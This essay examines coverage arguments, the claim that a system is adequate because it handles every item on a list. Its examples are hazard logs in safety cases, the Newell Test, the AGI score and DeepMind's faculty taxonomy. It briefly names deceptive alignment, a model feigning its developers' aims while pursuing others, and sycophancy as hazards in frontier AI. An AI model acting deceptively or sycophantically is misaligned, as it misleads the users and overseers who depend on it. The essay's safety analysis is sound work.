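# Coverage arguments for the completeness of AGI designs and safety cases

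## How a coverage argument works

A coverage argument is an argument that a system is adequate because it deals with every item on a list. Designers of artificial minds use such arguments, and so do people who certify aircraft, medical devices and, more recently, AI models.

Suppose a research group publishes a design for artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with abilities as broad as a human's. The group reasons that a mind needs perception, memory, reasoning and planning. The design has a component for each, so the group concludes that a machine built to it should be able to do what people can do.

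*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) uses the example of an insulin pump. The makers keep a hazard log, a running record of the ways the pump could hurt someone, with three entries: the patient's blood sugar may fall too low, it may rise too high, or the patient may get an infection from the device. If the makers can show that they have reduced each of these risks as far as is reasonably practicable, they conclude that the pump is safe enough for routine use.

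Both arguments break a vague question (will this think? is this safe?) into several smaller ones that someone can check. Checking them doesn't settle whether the answers together support the conclusion.

### Three premises

Getting from the list to the conclusion takes three premises:

1. Completeness premise: the list leaves out nothing that matters.
2. Item premise: the designers really have dealt with each item, and have not merely named it or ticked it off.
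3. Combination premise: items that the designers dealt with one at a time stay dealt with when the parts work together.

People tend to argue for the item premise at length and leave the other two unstated. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, a proposal for stricter safety arguments, object to this because they want each step of a safety argument to be deductive, so that true premises guarantee the conclusion. A step that runs through a list of components or hazards meets that standard only if there is evidence that the list is complete and that the claim "distributes over its elements". For example, being free of lead distributes over the parts of a machine, but being light enough to lift does not, since fifty light parts can make a heavy machine. Safety and intelligence often do not distribute either.

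The insulin pump shows what happens when the completeness premise is false. Earlier infusion pumps had caused allergic reactions in patients sensitive to the materials, but the log has no entry for this. Even if the makers controlled blood sugar and infection perfectly, the pump would still hurt people. The allergic reaction is an unlisted failure mode, meaning a way of failing that is on no list used to judge the system. Hawkins treats the discovery as evidence that the log itself may be incomplete. This is more worrying than the missing allergy entry, because adding a fourth entry for allergies would not address anything else the same search overlooked.

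The coverage argument for the AGI design would have a false item premise if the memory component stored every event but had no good way to find the relevant one. A reviewer with a checklist would still tick off memory, because the diagram has a box labeled "memory". But if someone told the machine on Monday that the stairs were broken, it could fail to retrieve the warning on Tuesday and walk down them.

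In safety work, the tick is also ambiguous because there are several ways to deal with a hazard. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) distinguishes arguments that an AI system lacks the ability to cause harm, that it has the ability but other measures control it, and that it has the ability but can be trusted not to use it. A tick beside "cyberattack" could stand for any of these. The arguments can also fail for different reasons. Better tools can give the model an ability it lacked, and a control can break.

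A failure of the combination premise is the hardest to notice, because every individual check passes. *Arguing from Hazard Analysis in Safety Cases* (Gleirscher and Carlan, 2017) uses the example of a train door controller that must, among other things, keep the doors locked while the train moves and let people open them by hand in an emergency once it has stopped. Suppose one engineer builds a lock that releases only when the speed sensor reads zero, so that a failed sensor can't unlock the doors while the train is moving. Another engineer fits an emergency handle and tests it on a stationary train with a working sensor. Both the lock and the handle pass their checks. If a collision then stops the train and cuts the sensor's cable, the lock stays shut as designed, and passengers can't open the doors with the handle.

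Shared causes create a less obvious version of the same problem. In Gleirscher and Carlan's example, the train can leave with its doors open if an optical sensor and its infrared backups all fail. If the main sensor fails on one trip in a thousand, and the backups together fail equally often and independently of it, they all fail on one trip in a million. But if frost disables them all on one trip in ten thousand, the rate of total failure is about a hundred times higher. Gleirscher and Carlan leave such common-cause failures out of their argument pattern for simplicity, but note that variants of the usual analyses can cover them.

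### Faculty lists and hazard lists

The AGI group has a faculty list, a list of abilities or components that a general intelligence is said to need. Such lists often accompany a cognitive architecture, a design that specifies the parts of a mind that stay the same while it learns and how those parts interact. The architecture includes the way a system stores and retrieves memories, but not the memories themselves, such as a telephone number. Soar and ACT-R, which researchers have developed over several decades, are probably the best-known cognitive architectures.

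The pump makers have a hazard list, which sets out the ways a system could cause harm. Safety engineers define a hazard as a potential source of harm, a hazardous event as an event that can cause harm, and risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*). By these definitions, insulin would be a hazard and an overdose a hazardous event, but engineers often call both hazards, as in the pump's log.

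The logic is the same for both kinds of list, but people discover omissions in them differently. A faculty list supports the claim that a machine will work. If the designers forgot a faculty, the machine fails at tasks that need it, usually soon and in front of its builders. If it fails half of those tasks, five attempts have about a 97% chance of exposing the gap.

A hazard list supports a claim that nothing bad will happen, so an incomplete list looks the same as a complete one until something bad happens. Suppose the list omits a hazard that injures one patient per thousand years of pump use. A hospital that runs ten pumps for ten years has about a 90% chance of seeing no injury from it. The staff could easily take those ten years without an injury as evidence that the list is complete.

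The contrast is one of degree. A gap in a faculty list can also stay hidden if the designers draw their test tasks from the same list, and hazards are sometimes discovered early, through near misses or older products, as the allergic reactions were. But a failed task only loses the developers an afternoon, whereas an unlisted hazard can kill a patient. Completeness is the usual worry with hazards, while the combination premise arguably matters more with faculties, because a mind whose parts don't work together achieves very little however many parts it has.

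Red teaming, in which people or programs try to make a system fail or cause harm, can find gaps before an accident reveals them. A red team can work through an existing hazard list, which tests the item premise, or search without one, which gives it some chance of finding a hazard that is on no list. Bloomfield and Rushby propose a written counterpart called a countercase, in which a separate team builds the best argument it can that the system is not safe. They point out that the two sides have unequal jobs, because the countercase needs only one strong objection, just as an attacker needs only one vulnerability while the defender has to guard them all.

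### The argument over identified hazards

In safety engineering, coverage arguments usually appear in safety cases. A safety case sets out, in an organized way, the reasoning and evidence for believing that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues take their wording of this definition from a 2007 UK Ministry of Defence publication, and they describe splitting the overall claim by identified hazard as best practice. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases much earlier, in 1965, according to Feakins and colleagues. Hawkins traces the wider practice to disasters such as the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the Flixborough factory explosion of 1974 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since written safety cases into the policies that govern their most capable models.

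Engineers usually draw a safety case as a tree. The main claim is at the top, smaller claims that together should establish it are below, and evidence such as test reports and analyses is at the bottom. Arguments are the reasoning steps that connect one level to the next. One common notation is called Claims, Arguments, Evidence after these elements. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) describes a small set of standard steps for building such trees. The relevant one here is decomposition, or "divide and conquer", which breaks a claim into parts.

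Holloway, in *Safety Case Notations*, a working paper from NASA's Langley Research Center, sets out a typical small case for a control system. In outline it runs:

- Claim: the control system is acceptably safe.
  - Claim: the developers have eliminated or sufficiently reduced all identified hazards.
    - Argument over all identified hazards (H1, H2, H3).
      - Claim: H1 can no longer occur. Evidence: formal verification, a mathematical proof about the design.
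      - Claim: H2, which would be catastrophic, has a probability below one in a million per year. Evidence: fault tree analysis, which works backwards from an accident to the combinations of failures that could produce it.
      - Claim: H3, which would be serious, has a probability below one in a thousand per year. Evidence: another fault tree analysis.
  - Claim: the developers built the software with the degree of care that these hazards call for. Evidence: records of the development process.

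The top claim could still be false even if everything under the three hazards were correct. The evidence covers only the "identified" hazards, H1, H2 and H3, which came from an earlier hazard analysis that the outline cites as background. The outline includes no claim that this analysis found every hazard. That is no great fault here, since Holloway's purpose was to compare ways of writing safety cases down. But *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* notes that outlines often leave out the side claim, the extra claim that justifies a step of this kind, to keep things short.

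Where the side claim does appear, it is often an assumption. The Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), which defines a widely used notation for safety arguments, uses this claim to illustrate assumptions. Its example shows a strategy of eliminating all hazards next to an oval with the words "All credible hazards have been identified". The standard defines an assumption as a statement that its author has deliberately left unsupported. Hawkins and Kelly, in *A Software Safety Argument Pattern Catalogue*, place nearly the same assumption in their template for software, on the condition that someone demonstrates it elsewhere, at the level of the whole system. An argument needs a completeness claim each time it splits something into parts, so their template also needs a second one at the next level down, that the engineers have found all the ways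 in which the software could contribute to each hazard.

In the pump example, Hawkins supports the completeness claim with a separate argument. The makers show that they followed a clear and rigorous process for finding hazards, that qualified people carried it out, and that others reviewed the result. They also set up a scheme for users to report hazards that appear once the pump is in service. This is sensible and probably the best that most manufacturers can do, but it is indirect. Good people following a good process are less likely to miss hazards, but a maker could have made the same argument for the log with no entry for allergies. Makers will also learn of some hazards through the reporting scheme only after someone has been hurt.

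When developers cannot yet show that a list is complete, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest adding a claim that reads "something missing here" or "other doubts" and leaving it without evidence, so that the gap stays visible. Developers can then assign rough, deliberately exaggerated confidence levels, such as 95% for a well-supported claim and 1% for the placeholder. If three hazard claims each get 95% and are independent, their product is about 86%. Multiplying by 1% for the placeholder brings confidence in the top claim below 1%. This figure helps the team see that it should work next on completing the list rather than on the three hazards, but it should not be taken as a measure of safety.

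The problem is worse for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. Pump makers can learn from decades of earlier pumps, but Feakins and colleagues say it is currently unclear which hazardous events frontier AI developers should be identifying. The top claim in their example is that an AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. They support it by addressing two hazardous events: deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' aims while pursuing others, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They say these are two of many, so the example would plainly fail on completeness if it were read as a finished argument.

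A list can also be short by choice. A 2024 proposal by Joshua Clymer and colleagues counts harm as catastrophic if it involves billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a model with a badly specified goal that does real but smaller damage becomes a hazard only when it crosses that threshold. Developers can reasonably restrict a safety case to the worst outcomes, but then the top claim must use "safe" in the same restricted sense.

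More recently, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) observed in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* that a good safety case used to be evidence that its writers understood the system. They think that pressure to release quickly and the use of AI to write the documents are weakening that inference. Coverage arguments seem especially vulnerable to this problem, because a language model can produce a plausible hazard list in a minute, with a mitigation for every entry, even if nobody has done the slow work that used to reveal missing hazards.

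### A bound on the total risk

A little arithmetic shows how much an incomplete list can matter. Let p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ be the probabilities that each of n listed hazards causes harm over some period, say a year. Let u be the probability that something not on the list does. Then

P(harm) ≤ p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ + u

This holds because any harm comes either from a listed hazard or from something else, and the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. The events need not be independent. If they can happen together, that probability is lower than the sum.

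Suppose each of 20 listed hazards has a probability of 0.001, and the risk from unlisted hazards is 0.005. The table shows what two rounds of safety work on the listed hazards achieve.

| Stage | Each listed hazard | All 20 together | Unlisted risk | Bound on total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.005 | 0.025 |
| After a hundredfold cut | 0.00001 | 0.0002 | 0.005 | 0.0052 |
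| After a further tenfold cut | 0.000001 | 0.00002 | 0.005 | 0.00502 |

The first round removes almost four fifths of the total, so it is well worth doing. The next round removes only about 3.5% of what is left, even though making 20 hazards ten times rarer may well be harder than anything the engineers did before. If they had instead found and eliminated half of the unlisted risk after the first round, the bound would have fallen to 0.0027.

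Each premise has a place in the formula. If the item premise fails, some of the p values are larger than those given in the safety case. If completeness fails, u is larger than people suppose, and in many safety cases they have set it to zero without saying so. Combination failures are easy to misplace. If engineers measured each hazard with the other parts of the system working normally, the p values don't include harm from interactions, like the locked doors after the collision, so that harm has to go into u.

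Work to reduce one term can also change others. Developers train language models on human ratings of their answers, partly to make harmful answers rarer. Feakins and colleagues note that this training can also make a model more sycophantic, meaning that it flatters users and agrees with them too readily. Any added risk from sycophancy partly offsets the gain from fewer harmful answers. It is counted in its own term if sycophancy is on the list, but otherwise it goes into u and nobody records it.

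In safety engineering, residual risk is the risk that remains after every listed hazard has been treated. The person or body responsible for the system decides whether to tolerate it. In the example, a manager who adds up the listed hazards after the first round would accept a risk of 0.0002, but the bound is 0.0052, which is 26 times as much.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, reach a similar result from another direction. They consider a report that puts the chance of some catastrophe at one in a billion. That figure, they argue, is only the probability given that the report's reasoning is sound. Writing X for the catastrophe and A for "the argument is sound", the full probability is

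P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

Suppose there is one chance in a thousand that the argument has a serious flaw, and one in a thousand that the catastrophe happens if the argument is flawed. The second term is then one in a million, and the total is a thousand times the report's estimate. Refining that estimate from one in a billion to one in a trillion would barely change the total. Like u in the bound, the second term sets a minimum that work inside the argument cannot lower.

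A flawed argument could have overstated the danger rather than understated it, and Ord and colleagues accept this in general. But when an estimate is already close to zero, nearly any correction will raise it. They also defend the one-in-a-thousand figure for flaws as generous, citing a statistical model of biomedical journals which estimated that between 0.1% and 1% of papers would face retraction if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Medical papers are only loosely comparable to safety cases, so this is weak evidence about any particular case, but it does make a figure of zero hard to defend.

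It is hard to estimate u because there is no entry to examine. A long run without failure provides some evidence, at least for software, and so does a reviewer's list of defeaters, which are stated reasons to doubt a claim or the step that supports it. Ord and colleagues recommend looking for a second, independent argument, since two arguments are less likely to both be flawed than either one is alone. For a hazard list, that would mean having another team search for hazards by a different method, without seeing the original list.

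## Scoring minds against a list, from the Newell Test to the AGI score

Allen Newell, an American psychologist and computer scientist who helped found the field of artificial intelligence, published thirteen criteria for a theory of the human mind in 1980 and a slightly different thirteen in 1990. Together they form an early list of mental faculties, and other researchers later graded theories against it.

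Newell was frustrated with psychology's schools of thought, changing fashions and recurring controversies, and he thought researchers had become so absorbed in specific issues that they had lost sight of the whole mind. He complained in particular about theories of short-term memory. A theory might predict very well which items on a list people would remember, but nobody had shown that a person with such a memory could function intelligently. If the theory implies that people can't follow a story they are reading, it is wrong, however well it fits the experiment.

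The criteria were supposed to correct this narrowness by listing the things any mind has to do. Newell spent less than two pages on them in 1980 and again in 1990, perhaps because he thought they were obvious. In 2003 John Anderson and Christian Lebiere of Carnegie Mellon University turned twelve of them into the Newell Test. They defended each criterion at more length and suggested how to grade it. For language, they proposed the kind of reading comprehension exam that people take. They found no satisfactory measure for development or evolution, and admitted that those grades were largely subjective.

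### The grades of 2003

Anderson and Lebiere graded two theories. One was their own, ACT-R, which models the mind as a store of facts and a set of if-then rules. Each fact has a level of activation, which is higher if the system has used the fact recently or often, or if the fact is related to what the system is attending to. The system retrieves more active facts faster. Rules that fit the current situation compete, and only one can fire at a time.

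The other theory was classical connectionism, their name for the main family of neural networks from the 1980s and 1990s. These networks consist of simple units joined by weighted connections. They learn by adjusting the weights in many small steps, without anyone writing facts or rules into them.

Anderson and Lebiere had planned to give letter grades to ACT-R alone, but during peer review they agreed to add a rival theory. They did not think they could fairly judge a contest that included their own theory, so they graded each theory on each criterion only relative to its performance on the other criteria. Each theory had to receive one "best", four "better", two "mixed", four "worse" and one "worst".

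| Criterion | Classical connectionism | ACT-R |
|---|---|---|
| Behave flexibly | Mixed | Better |
| Operate in real time | Worse | Best |
| Behave adaptively | Better | Better |
| Use vast amounts of knowledge | Worse | Mixed |
| Cope with errors and the unexpected | Mixed | Better |
| Integrate diverse knowledge | Worse | Mixed |
| Use natural language | Better | Worse |
| Have self-awareness | Worse | Worse |
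| Learn from the environment | Better | Better |
| Acquire abilities through development | Better | Worse |
| Arise through evolution | Worst | Worst |
| Be realizable in a brain | Best | Worse |

The two columns therefore can't be compared. Even a theory that did very well on everything would get four grades of "worse" and one of "worst".

ACT-R's highest score was for real-time operation, because every step in an ACT-R model takes a definite amount of time. Students in Anderson and Lebiere's classes built models that predicted how long people would take to do a task, without fitting any parameters to the data. ACT-R had models of only some parts of language, such as parsing and metaphor. Anderson and Lebiere also listed things ACT-R had no adequate mechanism for, including mental imagery, emotion and motivation.

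They wrote that one could imagine a system that satisfied all twelve criteria and still did not correspond to the human mind. A theory also had to match the details of how people behave in experiments, which was on neither of Newell's lists. In effect, they denied the completeness premise from the start. But they were using the list to find out where a theory needed work, and an incomplete list is good enough for that because a failure on any item is informative.

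### What the commentators disputed

The journal published the article with commentaries and a reply. Several commentators thought the list was too short. Petros Gelepithis noted that it omitted emotion, creativity, social cognition and culture, although Newell's 1990 list had included living in a social community. Anderson and Lebiere agreed that emotion and social behavior were well-justified additions. They said they had never meant the list to be exhaustive and had wanted a manageable number of criteria from an outside authority.

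David Spurrett argued for adding embodiment, meaning that a mind uses its body and physical environment. His best example is the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes together. They often turn a piece on the screen to see whether it fits, because this is faster and more reliable than turning it in their heads, so part of their thinking takes place outside their heads. Spurrett thought connectionism would get mixed marks on embodiment. It had done very well with a six-legged robot whose legs held back until other feet were secure, but it was unclear how a network would handle something like air traffic control. He thought ACT-R would do worse, since its models of driving ran in simulators where the driver can't feel the road or the engine. Anderson and Lebiere called this verdict ungenerous, citing ACT-R's record in modeling how people use computers, but they hoped somebody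 would take up work on robots.

Joseph Agassi compared the list with the Turing Test, in which a judge questions a hidden machine and tries to tell whether it is human. The judge can ask about anything, so nobody has to write down in advance what a mind consists of. A test with explicit criteria could replace the judge only if the criteria were complete, and Agassi said they were not. Red teams face a similar choice between working through a list and searching freely.

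Sylvain Sirois objected that some items favored particular theories, and singled out knowledge integration. Newell had called this criterion "symbols and abstractions", which would have favored theories built on symbols, as ACT-R partly is. Anderson and Lebiere noticed this and redefined it as an ability to combine pieces of knowledge, for example in analogy or inference, by whatever mechanism. But they also said they expected the mechanism to involve symbols, and Sirois thought the grading was still biased. His objection applies to faculty lists in general, because people who list what a mind needs usually have some idea of how minds work, and a design based on the same idea will tend to do well on their list.

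Niels Taatgen's objection seems the most damaging. The test gives credit for each area a theory covers but has no penalty for false predictions. It mostly checks whether a theory fails to predict things people do, rather than whether it predicts things they never do, and a theory can easily avoid the first kind of failure by being more flexible. For example, a theory with enough adjustable parameters can match any response time, so it gets credit for covering real-time behavior without explaining it.

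Taatgen wanted each criterion to include what a theory rules out. For example, ACT-R's account of the English past tense, which he had developed with Anderson, rules out a language in which common verbs are regular and rare ones irregular. Anderson and Lebiere recommended his elaborations to readers, but they didn't want to use the test to reject theories. They recalled that the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon used to answer such demands by saying he wanted to find out how a theory was wrong and how to improve it.

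Richard Young found the criterion of flexible behavior similarly loose. Anderson and Lebiere had interpreted it as computational universality, which roughly means that a system can carry out any computation given the right program. Almost any programmable system meets that standard, including many that are nothing like a mind. Young suggested that an architecture should find easy what people find easy and difficult what people find difficult, and Anderson and Lebiere agreed that this was better. Under their original criterion, a system could satisfy the item premise of a coverage argument without having the flexibility the item was meant to test.

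Hongbin Wang, Todd Johnson and Jiajie Zhang worried about the combination premise. A researcher could raise a theory's score by adding a separate subtheory for each weak criterion, such as one for consciousness and another for evolution. The result might score well and still be a collection of separate parts, which was Newell's original complaint.

Anderson and Lebiere had experienced this with ACT-R. It originally covered little of perception and movement, so the team imported most of the system for both from another architecture, EPIC. At first this was a simple addition, but the team later found that the parts of ACT-R that held goals and retrieved memories had to be redesigned to work more like the new parts, which changed the architecture fundamentally. New applications to language had so far not changed the architecture. A faculty list cannot show in advance which additions will require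 a redesign.

### The grades in hindsight

Connectionism's grades of "worse" for using vast amounts of knowledge and for integrating knowledge look odd today, because both are strengths of current neural networks. Language models can answer questions on almost any subject and combine ideas from several subjects in one reply.

Anderson and Lebiere based the grades on limits of the networks of the time. Networks suffered from catastrophic interference, meaning that when they were trained on one body of facts and then on another, the new facts tended to overwrite the old ones. Methods that worked on small problems were not guaranteed to work on large ones. As for integration, connectionists had few models of analogy, and the best known of these needed methods outside classical connectionism. Even a pattern that infants can learn, such as a syllable followed by a different one said twice, was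 a challenge. Anderson and Lebiere remarked that the models were "hardly ready to take the SAT", the American college entrance exam.

The grades described networks that existed in 2003. Today's networks are different, so they don't show that the grades were wrong. Modern language models still learn by backpropagation, as many older networks did, but they also use attention, an operation that lets the representation of each word draw on other words in the text. Developers train them on a large part of what people have put online, with the subjects mixed together, which avoids much of the overwriting. Some commentators said in 2003 that the definition of connectionism was too narrow. Ron Sun, for example, thought dividing the work among several networks might prevent interference. In their reply, Anderson and Lebiere withdrew a claim that classical connectionism represented the bulk of neural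 network research.

The Newell Test evaluated theories of the human mind, and the success of language models doesn't make connectionism a good one. Newell's real-time criterion applied to learning as well as performance, since the ability to learn something is no use if learning it takes a lifetime. A model that needs far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime would do badly on that criterion.

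The episode does show that a low mark on a faculty list is weak evidence about what an approach can eventually do. Anderson and Lebiere suspected that if connectionists took the criteria seriously, they would move toward symbols and end up with something more like ACT-R. The networks that acquired vast knowledge did so mainly through more data, more computing power and a better network design. Vast knowledge did matter, as the list implied, but the list didn't indicate how hard each gap would be to close.

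### The AGI score

Anderson and Lebiere took up the idea of a "Cognitive Decathlon", which Vere had proposed in 1992. Systems would compete on their total score across many cognitive events, so they would need to beat other all-rounders but not the specialists in each event. In October 2025 a large group of AI researchers published a very similar proposal with ten events.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as a well-educated adult's. To make this measurable, it uses the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human abilities. Psychologists built this theory from about a century of test results, mainly using factor analysis, a statistical method that groups tests together when the same people tend to do well on them. The groups become broad abilities, such as reasoning or visual processing, each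 of which divides into narrower ones.

The AGI score has ten domains worth 10% each, and a total of 100% means AGI. The published scores are for OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025).

| Domain (each out of 10%) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
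| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

The zeros were for long-term memory storage, the ability to learn new things from recent experience and keep them, such as a user's preferences or the plot of a film. GPT-5 scored nearly full marks for knowledge but zero for storing anything new. In 2003, Anderson and Lebiere gave connectionism almost the opposite grades, "better" at learning and "worse" at vast knowledge. But their grade for learning covered whatever a network picked up in training, while the AGI score covers what a model can learn after training. Learning after training is still hard, probably in part because of the old problem of new knowledge overwriting old.

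The score also includes something like what Taatgen wanted. Its long-term memory retrieval component covers precision as well as fluency, so a model loses marks for making things up.

The score is supposed to measure whether an AI matches an educated adult, so the premise that the list is complete could be wrong. The list would be complete by definition only if AGI simply meant a score of 100%. In favor of the list, *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), an assessment of definitions of AGI, notes that the ten-domain structure came from an existing theory. Nobody can therefore quietly drop a domain after seeing a favorite model do badly on it. But the assessment also points out that breadth here means coverage of many domains, and a model doesn't have to show that it can transfer its abilities to new conditions.

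Some omissions are deliberate. A standard version of the theory has sixteen broad abilities. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) reports that the AGI score leaves out six physical or sensory ones. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that they want to measure the mind, not the quality of its sensors and limbs. Spurrett would presumably have objected that the mind can't be separated from them so easily.

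Factor analysis leaves a less visible gap because it works on differences between people, so it cannot detect an ability that all healthy adults have to about the same degree. Every adult knows that a cup still exists after someone puts it in a cupboard, so no adult intelligence test has a factor for it. This doesn't matter for comparing people, but an AI could lack the abilities that psychologists never needed to test. Hendrycks and colleagues include a domain for general knowledge with questions about common sense, which should reveal some of these gaps, but only those that someone thinks to ask about.

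### Averages that punish a weak spot

A system with full marks in nine domains and none in the tenth would have an AGI score of 90%. If the missing domain were memory storage, the system would be unable to remember its user's name from one week to the next. Fourati (2025) objects in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* that the ordinary average lets strength in one domain make up for failure in another, whereas real abilities depend on each other. Reasoning, for example, requires working memory.

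Fourati's alternative uses generalized means, a family of averages that includes the ordinary one. Write each domain score as a number s between 0 and 1. For n domains and an exponent p, the generalized mean is

M(p) = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

The formula raises each score to the power p, averages the results, and raises that average to the power 1/p. At p = 1 this gives the ordinary (arithmetic) mean. As p falls, low scores count for more. The formula is undefined at p = 0, but as p approaches 0 the result approaches the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of the n scores. At p = −1 the result is the harmonic mean, and as p goes toward minus infinity it approaches the lowest score.

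A system that scores 0.9 in one domain and 0.1 in another has an arithmetic mean of 0.5, a geometric mean of 0.3 and a harmonic mean of 0.18. For a system that scores 0.5 in both domains, all three means are 0.5.

GPT-5's scores on the same scale are 0.9, 1, 1, 0.7, 0.4, 0, 0.4, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.3. For p = 0.5, the square roots add up to about 7.01, their average is 0.701, and squaring that gives 0.49. A single zero would make the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces any zero with one millionth. The other nine scores multiply to about 0.0073, multiplying by one millionth gives 0.0000000073, and the tenth root of that is 0.15.

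The coherence-based measure is the average of M(p) over all values of p from −1 to 1:

| Exponent p | Type of mean | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Arithmetic | 57% |
| 0.5 | Between arithmetic and geometric | 49% |
| 0 | Geometric | 15% |
| −0.5 | Between geometric and harmonic | 0.01% |
| −1 | Harmonic | 0.001% |
| All values from −1 to 1 | Coherence-based measure | 23% |

Fourati reports 24% for GPT-5, starting from a total of 58% instead of 57%. GPT-4 falls from 27% to 7%. The hypothetical system with nine perfect domains and no memory storage falls from 90% to about 38%.

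The objection to the ordinary average is fair, but the replacement is very sensitive to how bad the worst domain is. Suppose GPT-5's memory storage had been 1% or 30% of full marks instead of zero, with everything else the same:

| Memory storage, share of full marks | Arithmetic mean | Coherence-based measure |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (counted as one millionth) | 57% | 23% |
| 1% | 57% | 36% |
| 30% | 60% | 54% |

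Going from 0% to 1% adds 13 points, while going from 1% to 30% adds only 18 more. Few psychological tests could reliably distinguish 0% from 1%, so a good part of the gap between 57% and 24% depends on a difference that the tests can't really measure. Fourati does discuss the 30% case, to illustrate how much improving a single weak point could help.

The evidence that abilities limit each other is also indirect. Fourati cites the well-established finding that people who do well in one broad ability tend to do well in others. This correlation across people could exist even if no ability depended on any other, for instance if good health and schooling improved them all. There is better evidence that poor working memory limits reasoning in people, but whether it limits reasoning in a language model to the same extent is an open question.

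As a further check, Fourati compares the results with ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles designed to require reasoning about unfamiliar problems. Versions of GPT-5 solved about 10% to 18% of them, much closer to 24% than to 58%. But this agreement was probably a coincidence, because the percentages are on unrelated scales. ARC Prize, the organization behind the puzzles, lists GPT-6, which OpenAI released in September 2026, at 95%. If GPT-6 still had no long-term memory storage, its coherence-based score could be no higher than about 38%, however good it was at everything else.

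Changing how the scores are averaged doesn't help with the completeness premise, because an average can only combine domains that are on the list. It doesn't test the combination premise either. Despite its name, the coherence-based measure uses the same ten separate scores, so it doesn't measure whether a model can use its vision, memory and reasoning together on one job. Testing that requires tasks that need several abilities at once, such as those in the benchmark *GIM* (2026). Its results show that models with similar overall scores can have visibly different strengths across its seven task categories, a difference that no single score can show.

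There don't seem to be any newer AGI scores. In August 2026, the website that Hendrycks and colleagues set up for the score still had results only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) reports that after the release of GPT-6 Astra, the most capable version of GPT-6, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, both said or suggested that AGI had arrived. Neither named a definition or a test.

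### Google DeepMind's ten faculties

In March 2026 a group at Google DeepMind published another ten-item list in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026). The paper names eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing outputs such as speech or movement), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning and self-restraint. It adds two composite faculties, problem solving and social cognition, which combine several of the basic ones.

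They write that they aimed to create a practical framework for evaluation, which they call a starting point, not "*the* definitive account of all of cognition". A list based on humans could be too long, because some human abilities may not matter in a machine, and too short, because machines will probably turn out to have cognitive processes that people lack. They do hypothesize that the ten faculties capture the key capabilities a system needs to be both highly general and highly capable. This is also a completeness premise, but they present it as something to test.

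Comparing the two lists gives a rough check on both. Speed is a full domain in the AGI score, but Burnell and colleagues leave it off their list of faculties because it depends partly on hardware and network connections. They recommend measuring it separately. The AGI score also has domains for mathematics and reading that the DeepMind taxonomy lacks, while the taxonomy includes metacognition and attention as faculties, which are not domains in the AGI score. Some of the differences are only in how the lists group abilities. For example, the AGI score puts planning and understanding other people's minds under on-the-spot reasoning. Still, the two expert groups' disagreement over the main headings makes it hard to be confident that either has found everything. The lists were also not independent, since the DeepMind group knew of the AGI score and thought that existing efforts failed to cover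 the full breadth of human cognition.

The composite faculties are a sensible response to the combination premise. Burnell and colleagues say that understanding a system requires knowing how well it can apply several faculties together, and they list this ability separately. Designers who build systems from a list of competencies have also tried to account for how those competencies combine, as in CogPrime, a design argued to be sufficient for human-level AI.

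Burnell and colleagues also avoid a single total score. Evaluators would give the same tasks to an AI and to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, and would keep the tasks private so the answers couldn't leak into training data. The result would be a profile showing the share of these people the AI outperformed in each faculty. The profiles in the paper are of hypothetical systems. Good private tests don't yet exist for much of the list, and they see large gaps in the tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition.

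Deciding what to test is also difficult. Burnell and colleagues want evaluators to test the whole system, including any built-in tools, but they concede that the result then depends on the harness, the software that connects a model to its tasks. In an extreme example, AGI Society reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which an AI explores unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions, and 99.9% with a harness that preserved the model's reasoning from one request to the next. Anyone ticking off an item such as "can work out the rules of a new environment" would therefore have to specify the harness.

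The taxonomy covers what a system can do, but not what it tends to do. Burnell and colleagues say that willingness to take risks and alignment with human values need their own evaluations. A perfect profile would therefore support the claim that a system is capable, but not that it is safe.

### Abilities and finished work

Burnell and colleagues also insist that cognitive tests are no substitute for trying a system on the work it will do. The Remote Labor Index does this on a large scale. Mantas Mazeika, who also worked on the AGI score, introduced it with colleagues in October 2025. It gives AI agents freelance projects that people had been paid to complete, and measures how often the result is at least as good as the human professional's.

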